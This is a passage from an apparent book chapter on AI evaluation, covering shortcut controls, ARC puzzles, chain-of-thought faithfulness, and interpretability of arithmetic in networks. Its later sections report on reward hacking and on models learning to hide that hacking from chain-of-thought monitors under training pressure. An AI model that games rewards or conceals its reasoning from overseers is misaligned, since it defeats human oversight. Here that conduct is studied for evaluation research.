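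Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used this design in 2024 to test a claim that GPT-3 could reason by analogy as well as people. The evidence included letter puzzles. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and three GPT models similar puzzles with an altered alphabet printed in the prompt. If the new alphabet had *x* after *l*, the answer would be *ijkx*. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply.

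The fall in scores suggests that the models had relied on the familiar alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had made the original claim, objected that the new puzzles also required counting places in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time found difficult. GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when allowed to write and run code. Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models could name the next letter in the new alphabets, but some puzzles required steps of more than one letter. A lower score may therefore mean that the change removed a shortcut the model needed, or that the new version demands more of an ordinary skill. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

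*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) raised the number of answer options to 100. Models that were nearly perfect with a few options often did much worse with 100. Longer prompts are harder to handle in any case, so the researchers also ran versions padded to the same length, and found that the main cause was the many similar options rather than the length. But choosing among 100 similar options takes finer knowledge than choosing among four, so the drop does not prove that the models had used a shortcut on the easier version.

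Piercy and colleagues gave three AI agents multiple-choice questions about long videos and withheld the options until it was time to choose. These agents search a video in several steps, and the options may guide the search. If one option mentions a red car, for example, the agent can look for a red car. When the agents searched without the options, accuracy on LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, fell from 82.3% to 79.2% for one agent and from 73.7% to 70.3% for another, but rose from 76.3% to 77.6% for the third.

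The small changes suggest that the agents did not depend much on the options during the search, though they could still have used them to eliminate answers at the end. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about text questions. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to models' performance as long as the models reasoned before they saw the options.

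Removing the options completely can be misleading, because the model's free-text answers then have to be graded. On EgoSchema, another video benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the right option 80.6% of the time. When it answered in its own words, one grading model accepted only 22.6% of the answers and another accepted 30.2%. But when Piercy and colleagues had a separate model match the same written answers to the nearest option, 73.9% were right, so most of the apparent drop came from the grading.

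If the score doesn't fall when an evaluator removes a cue, the model did not need that cue. It may still have used another shortcut, or switched to one after the change. It may also have memorised the original item and recognised it despite the change. An evaluator can separate these possibilities by using several alterations that would affect the score differently depending on the model's route.

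| Alteration | Memorised answers | Shortcut based on a cue | Intended route |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question, same cue | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Old question, cue removed but wording still familiar | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| New question, cue points to a wrong answer | Fails | Gives that wrong answer | Succeeds |

These predictions assume that a model uses one method throughout the test. A model that has memorised some items and uses cues on others will give mixed results, as some of the monkeys did. It helps to give people the altered items too, since a change that lowers their scores has probably made the task harder.

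### Models with equal scores

An altered test can also reveal differences between models that look identical on the ordinary one. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models scored almost equally on the standard test, but their scores differed much more on blurred or otherwise degraded photographs. Similarly, networks that were equally good at detecting eye disease performed differently on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

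D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Several rules fit both the training data and the standard test, as they did with the stars and moons, and which one a network learns depends on chance. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a result for one trained model holds for another with the same design and score, and has to run the controls again whenever a developer retrains a model.

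### Useful features that people cannot see

Some unintended features are real properties of the world that people don't notice, rather than flaws in a test like those described so far. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this with adversarial examples, which are pictures invisibly altered to mislead image-recognition networks. They altered each photograph in a collection until a network misclassified it, then labelled it to match the network's classification. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with these labels.

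The new network did far better than chance on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It had learned to recognise cats from pictures of dogs. Only the faint patterns connected its training labels with real cats, so those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats and help to identify them. However, these photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so the experiment does not show that the patterns would be equally useful for pictures from elsewhere.

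In 2018 Google researchers led by Ryan Poplin reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with high accuracy. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could predict patients' recorded race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Body size, disease and bone density did not explain the result. The networks still succeeded after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that they no longer looked like X-rays.

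Evaluators can check whether a feature is a shortcut by testing whether it still works when conditions change. They cannot tell by asking whether a person would use it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. By contrast, the networks that Gichoya and colleagues tested could also predict patients' race from X-rays taken at hospitals whose images they had not trained on.

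The evaluator can also hold a suspected cause constant, for example by comparing patients of the same size who were scanned on the same machine. The most direct test is to move the feature, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag, but this is difficult when nobody knows what the feature is. Ilyas and colleagues had a network calculate the changes, so they could put the patterns of a cat into a picture of a dog even though they couldn't see the patterns themselves.

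A feature that works at every hospital may still be a bad one to use. A network that can recognise race in an X-ray might give patients of different races different diagnoses for the same disease. Its developers might not notice, because its average accuracy could still be high at every hospital. To check, they would have to compare its errors across racial groups.

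## What models say about how they solved a test

A control experiment can only rule out a route that an evaluator has already thought of. To learn about other routes, evaluators can ask a language model how it got its answer, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did with a set of visual puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The replies described methods that the puzzles' designers had not foreseen, but a model's account of its own method may not be true.

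### Puzzles with a rule to find

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 as a measure of humanlike general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and in each pair the second grid is a changed version of the first. The solver has to find the rule behind the changes and produce the exact result for a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to need only very basic knowledge, such as knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple shapes.

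In 2023, Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues released ConceptARC, an easier variant of ARC. It has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The tasks for one concept differ in layout and difficulty, so a solver needs a flexible grasp of the concept to get them all right.

Beger and colleagues gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. The models received the grids either as pictures or as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. They had to return the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared the models' answers with those from the 2023 study, in which paid volunteers saw the grids as pictures.

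The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They classed a rule as intended if it used the concept the designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and wrong if it did not fit the examples. Four people independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on about 85%.

In one task, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects and keep everything in between. A volunteer and Claude both gave this rule. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong result on the new grid. Someone looking at coloured shapes would be unlikely to think of this rule, because the tie-break depends on knowing that red is coded as 2 and green as 3. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest shapes, which did not fit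 the examples.

In another task, where digits stand for colours, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest digits and return the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer. In a made-up row coded 2, 4, 7, both rules give 4. If the first two squares swap, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 4.

### Scores that were too high and too low

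The table shows the results when the models reasoned at medium effort and could run Python code. The last column includes tasks in which the model stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong.

| Test-taker and format | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Tasks with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pictures | 73% | 7% | Not known |
| o3, digits | 76% | 27% | 57% |
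| Gemini, digits | 60% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude, digits | 55% | 19% | 57% |
| o3, pictures | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemini, pictures | 6% | 21% | 24% |
| Claude, pictures | 7% | 39% | 14% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 did slightly better than people (77% when it could not run code), but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule that the designers had not intended or that did not fit the examples. Its score is therefore higher than the rate at which it found the concept. The scores also make the models look more different than they are, since o3 beat Claude by about 20 percentage points but stated the intended rule no more often. Claude lost some of those points by writing the grid in the wrong format, for instance with commas between the rows. If such answers count, its score without code rises from 60% to 73%.

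With pictures, by contrast, the scores understate how often the models find the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of the tasks but solved only 29.2%, and the gap was larger for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could not apply a rule they had stated correctly. Millière and Rathkopf call it auxiliary oversight when a tester mistakes this kind of failure for a missing ability.

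An unintended rule can still be a good one, and Beger and colleagues avoid calling such rules incorrect. With digits, however, o3 stated the intended rule in about 275 tasks and got 96% of those grids right. In about 137 tasks it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples, and it got only 55% of those grids right. Gemini's figures are almost the same. Since many of the unintended rules failed on the next grid, most of them look like shortcuts.

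A few rules are harder to classify. In one "inside and outside" task, Gemini decided which magenta squares to erase by checking whether they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers counted this as unintended, but a programmer might well define "outside" that way. The rule would work for many other grids, though not for the middle of a large magenta block, where squares touch no black ones. By contrast, Claude found the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes by looking for the one that filled the least of its own outline. That works when the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, but fails when an upper shape is hollow.

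### How far the comparison with people holds

The gap between 27% for o3 and 7% for people is uncertain. The 2023 study collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied right answers. If all of those unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who write an unclear rule have often understood the task, but the gap could still be much smaller than 20 points.

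People also saw pictures, while the models did best with digits, and nobody has checked whether people given digits would use the same numerical shortcuts. When o3 was given pictures, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or wrong rule, which gives a partial answer. However, o3 could use code to turn a picture back into numbers, and a sensible rule can look wrong if the model misread the picture.

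Individual examples deserve less weight than the overall rates. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks. The overall rates hardly changed between runs, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of those tasks. Gemini might have found the top and bottom objects on another attempt.

### Newer models and the original ARC

ARC became well known through a contest that offered $600,000 for a program scoring above 85%. The best entry in 2024 reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, Chollet's team tested an early version of o3 on a similar set of 100 tasks. It scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell, who also worked on the ConceptARC study, mentions an estimate of nearly $5,000 per task in computing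 costs.

Beger and colleagues later tried GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on the original test (now called ARC-AGI-1) and on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They ran each test twice with the usual digits and twice with symbols such as "?" and "&" in their place.

| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% and 81% | 63% and 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23% and 23% | 17% and 13% |

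GPT-5.2 worked at medium effort, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores underestimate what AI can now do on the two tests. The drop is more informative than the scores themselves because the colour code is arbitrary, and a model that had found the intended rules should do equally well with either version. The researchers infer that models have adapted to the digits, probably by training on ARC tasks. Alternatively, rows of punctuation may be harder for a model to read. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for.

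The models' stated rules led the researchers to this experiment. They had seen models compare colour codes as if they were quantities, which nobody could have guessed from the scores, so they removed the numbers to see what would happen. A model's account can be useful in this way even if it is false, as long as it suggests a route that a control experiment can test.

### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

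Beger and colleagues needed some sign that the models' rules described what the models had done before using those rules as evidence in their own right. They compared each rule with its accompanying grid. When the input was digits, the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. This held for both correct and incorrect grids.

This shows that the models were consistent, but a model could have found the grid some other way and then written a rule to fit it. People do this too. Von Osten sincerely but wrongly explained how his horse understood him. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, described adding two numbers by carrying digits, but researchers who looked inside it found a different method. A better check on a ConceptARC rule would be to give the model a new grid on which its stated rule and the intended rule produce different results. If its answer follows the stated rule,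 that rule probably describes its method.

The same doubt applies to the working that many models write before they answer, called a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12, and it writes that the long side is 13, so the perimeter is 30.

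- **Causal relevance:** each step makes a difference to the answer. If someone changes the 13 to a 14 and the model still answers 30, it was not using that step.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the written steps and not from something else. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model answers 32 as though it had done the sum, its steps are a cover for copying.
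- **Completeness:** the steps mention everything that mattered much to the answer. They need not list every calculation inside the network.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law.

The last condition does not fit well with the others. Barez and colleagues say that it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they then describe all four as necessary. An evaluator would be mistaken to insist on it. A pupil who explains that he always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger has faithfully described an unsound method, which is what his teacher needs to know.

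The completeness of a model's explanation matters most for finding unintended routes. A model could write ten correct steps, all of which it used, and leave out that it had seen the answer before or had recognised the question as part of a safety test.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a model's true process from its text, so researchers introduce a known cause and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a complete account would mention the hint.

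Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it led to wrong answers. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the models had chosen.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length by putting an answer into the prompt as a hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans found the same year that R1 mentioned hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same reasoning training. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make it more likely to mention what influenced it. The two figures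 for R1 are far apart, so a rate measured with one set of hints is a poor guide to how often the model would mention a different influence.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have warned that tests of this kind can make models look less faithful than they are. A model may leave out the hint but still depend on the steps it writes, which makes its account incomplete but not invented. The tests can also make models look more faithful than they are, since a model that always mentions planted hints might still fail to mention a cue that nobody planted.

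For an evaluator, these rates mean that a confession counts for much more than silence. Suppose a model is equally likely to have used a hint or not. If it used the hint, it mentions it 25% of the time, and if it did not, it wrongly says that it did 1% of the time (an invented figure). Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the model writes | Ratio of the two probabilities | Probability that it used the hint |
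|---|---|---|
| Mentions using the hint | 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25 | 96% |
| Says nothing about it | 0.75 ÷ 0.99 = 0.76 | 43% |

Silence barely moves the estimate from 50%. Even at R1's higher rate of 59%, it would lower the estimate only to 29%.

### Changing the written steps

Another way to test a chain of thought, used by Tamera Lanham and colleagues in 2023, is to alter it and let the model continue. For example, a model might write that 144 is 12 × 12 before giving 12 as the square root. If it gives the same answer after someone deletes that line, the line had little effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' chains of thought tended to be less faithful by such measures.

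Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for similar breaks in unedited reasoning. Some models made a mistake in one step and used the right value later without any correction. On hard problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, models sometimes reached the right answer despite a leap that did not follow. Evaluators can spot such cases by reading carefully, because the text contradicts itself, but careful reading won't show that a consistent account describes a method the model didn't use.

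Deleting a step can mislead in both directions. Networks often have several routes to the same answer, and when an experimenter blocks one, another may take over. The model might therefore have used the step originally but still reach the same answer without it. The edited text is also unlike anything the model would write, so the model may go wrong because the text is strange and not because it needed the missing step.

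Writing before answering can help a model even when it doesn't use the content of what it wrote. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models that could solve certain problems only when they produced a row of dots before answering. The dots carried no meaning, but each one gave the network another round of computation. Part of the benefit of a long chain of thought may also come from the extra computation and not from the words.

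### When written reasoning is good evidence

The case for reading a model's reasoning anyway rests on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without it. A person can multiply 7 by 8 and invent an explanation afterwards, but usually needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a model likewise needs written steps to do a task, those steps are part of how it reaches the answer. They found that models doing such tasks had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor, a person or program that reads the reasoning for signs of trouble.

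In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that monitors can detect reward hacking in practice by reading the reasoning of agents in training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route that the task's designers did not want. The written reasoning can be incomplete, as long as the model writes down something revealing often enough. One such sentence in a long text can be enough to start an investigation.

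Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% of the papers relied on the text as a true account of how the model worked, as did 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. A doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis, and a sound argument is useful even if the model found the diagnosis in another way. But the doctor can't use that argument to judge whether the model will be right for the next patient.

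Some people object that faithfulness is too strict a standard, since humans also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Barez and colleagues reply that courts and employers can check what people say against documents and other evidence, while many people who use a model's chain of thought check nothing. They add that researchers can examine the inside of a model in ways that would be wrong with a person, and that training can teach a model to leave its aims out of its written reasoning.

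### What happens when training acts on the written reasoning

In an experiment, Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text and went on cheating.

Google reported a similar case in October 2026, after using an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. During training, words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

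If the number of hacks grew as fast as the signs of them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the training was working, but reading the reasoning for any mention of a hack would still have caught almost two-thirds of the hacks at the end.

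Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The pressure on the written reasoning is therefore the likely cause, but two runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence when it comes from a high-scoring model than from one that cannot easily leave things out, although a high score does not mean that a model hides anything.

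Models may also write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a September TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. Emmons and colleagues' argument applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing. If a model can do more of the work before it writes the next word, there will be fewer such tasks, and evaluators will learn less from reading its reasoning.

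## What inspection of a model's internals shows

When a model works something out without writing it down, the steps still take place as numbers inside the network. Thompson had to guess at stray physical effects in his chip, but a language model is software, so anyone with a copy can record and change every number it computes on the way to an answer. Finding out what the numbers mean is harder. Interpretability researchers have made the most progress on arithmetic, because they know the right answers and can write down in advance what several possible methods would look like.

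### Reading and altering a network

A transformer processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Each neuron responds to some pattern in a list by adding to the numbers in that list. After the last layer, the network scores each possible next token, and a higher score makes that token more likely.

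To find out whether a list contains some fact, researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict the fact from that list alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to Meta's Llama 3 8B. Their probes predicted the answer accurately only from the last token's list, and only from layer 16 onwards.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, the warmth of a computer's case can show that the computer is busy, though the computer doesn't use the warmth to calculate. Researchers therefore also alter the activations and check whether the answer changes. They may switch off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average value, which is called ablation. Thompson did much the same when he forced the cells of his circuit to a constant output.

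Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another, a method called patching. Nikankin and colleagues stored a component's activations from a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and inserted them while the model processed "226 − 68 =". If the model then becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component carries something the answer depends on.

### A network that adds on a circle

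Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. People do similar sums with clocks, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get almost all the unseen pairs right too.

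The researchers worked out how. For numbers *a* and *b* and a divisor *p*, the network uses this method:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2π*ka*/*p* or 2π*kb*/*p*, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. It adds the two angles with trigonometric identities. Writing *A* and *B* for the angles, cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.
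3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is largest when *c* is the right remainder.
4. It adds up the scores from several values of *k* and favours the answer with the highest total.

Take 5 + 4 with *p* = 7 and *k* = 1. Each step of 1 is a seventh of a circle, about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975, which belong to an angle of 102.9°. That is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The scores agree:

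| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(9 − *c*)/7) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose one of them. The network avoids this by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each of its neighbours about −2.

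Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. They also tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies made them slightly better. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency did not change its accuracy. If the network had depended on another method, at least one of the last two changes should have made its predictions worse.

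Inspection also showed that the network began switching from memorised answers to the circle before its scores on unseen pairs improved. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its scores on both training and unseen pairs hardly moved, so from the scores alone it appeared to be only memorising. Over the same period, however, removing the five frequencies from the output did steadily more damage to performance on the training pairs. The improvement on unseen pairs came later, as training removed the memorised answers.

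### A second method with the same score

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks with a divisor of 59. They called Nanda's method the clock and described another, the pizza, in networks whose attention heads could not vary what they attended to. Both types of network reached 100% accuracy.

The pizza method also puts numbers on a circle, but it finds the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4 o'clock, and both midpoints lie towards 2. The sum 10 + 6 also comes to 4 o'clock, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The midpoints of all pairs with the same total fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

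This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the totals differ. The formula shows the same weakness:

pizza score = |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, and the second is the clock's score. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 leave a remainder of 2. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. This difference is what animal psychologists call a signature, and it appears in the scores even when every answer is correct.

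A pizza network compensates by using several circles, so pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got everything right. A wrong explanation can also fit much of a network's behavior. On each isolated circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores, but the clock formula explained 75%.

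Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to meet the researchers' criterion. Zhong and colleagues found lines and more complicated curves in some of the others but left the study of those networks' methods for later work.

Researchers still disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each. Both kinds of network arranged pairs of numbers in nearly the same flat disc before the neurons acted on them. After studying hundreds of networks, the team concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm and that the clock, as originally described, does not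 arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also fits both designs into one scheme, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which the network combines partial clues that together leave only one answer.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested new networks for the signature, using a measure from Zhong and colleagues that is close to 1 when the distance between the two numbers does not affect the score and close to 0 when it determines the score. Zhong's examples had measured 0.85 for the clock and 0.17 for the pizza. The new networks all measured between 0.976 and 0.990, so they showed no sign of the pizza's weakness. But they used a different divisor and were trained differently, so the results don't settle what happened in the earlier networks.

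An evaluator often doesn't need to settle this dispute. Whether two networks count as the same depends partly on how much detail the description includes. For predicting mistakes, it matters more whether a network is less reliable on nearly opposite numbers, which the evaluator can measure directly.

### A helix in three language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three openly available models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

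Inspection shows that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, like a step on a spiral staircase. The height gives the number's size, and the position round the stairs gives its place in a repeating cycle. The models use four cycles, with lengths of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cycle of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the cycle of 10 tracks the last digit. To add 36 and 59, a model can turn the cycle of 10 by six tenths of a full turn and then by nine tenths, which leaves it at five tenths, so the answer ends in 5.

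To test this, they gave GPT-J one sum and patched in a helix for the first number of another sum, then measured how far the scores moved towards the other sum's answer. The helix, with only nine components, produced 86% of the effect of patching in the complete activations. A standard statistical summary with the same number of components produced 74%, and a polynomial 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the original helix did not work just because it could fit any data.

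Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers conclude that the models use the clock method, but they could not isolate the most important step, which combines the two helices into one.

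The account also fits some models and tasks better than others. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. When the task was to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than looking up whole sums or following one general procedure. Many neurons each apply a rough rule, and the model gives the answer with the most support.

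One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with those of about thirty other numbers. In a simplified version of the method, a second neuron might raise the scores of numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178 ahead, and a third might raise those of numbers from 155 to 165, which makes 158 the only number raised by all three.

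The researchers identified the neurons with the most influence on the answer, 200 in each of 16 layers for each type of calculation. They matched 91% of these to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because other rules supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more.

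The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. An evaluator therefore could not predict the failures by listing the model's rules and looking for problems that few of them cover.

The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a cycle of 10 and also applies a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of such cycles, and the modeled neurons achieved about 75% of the real ones' performance. Nikankin and colleagues think the cycles are only part of the mechanism. Both groups supported their accounts by altering the models, but neither account explains everything the models do.

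### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The substitute replaces the model's neurons with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something a person can name. For each prompt, the researchers traced which features affected which others, then checked the result by altering the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

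Researchers found that the model runs two calculations in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Claude said it had used the schoolbook method of carrying digits. When the researchers traced the original answer again in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that gave it no knowledge of its own method.

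Barez and colleagues call the memorised rules "latent shortcuts" that only inspection can expose. But a method the model leaves out of its explanation may still work when conditions change. People also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and combining an estimate with a correct last digit works well for adding small numbers.

The rule for 6 and 9 also works outside plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model had to predict the end time of a measurement in a table of astronomical observations, and when it had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" could not explain this, so the result is good evidence that Claude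 has a reusable way of adding last digits.

### Over what range these methods work

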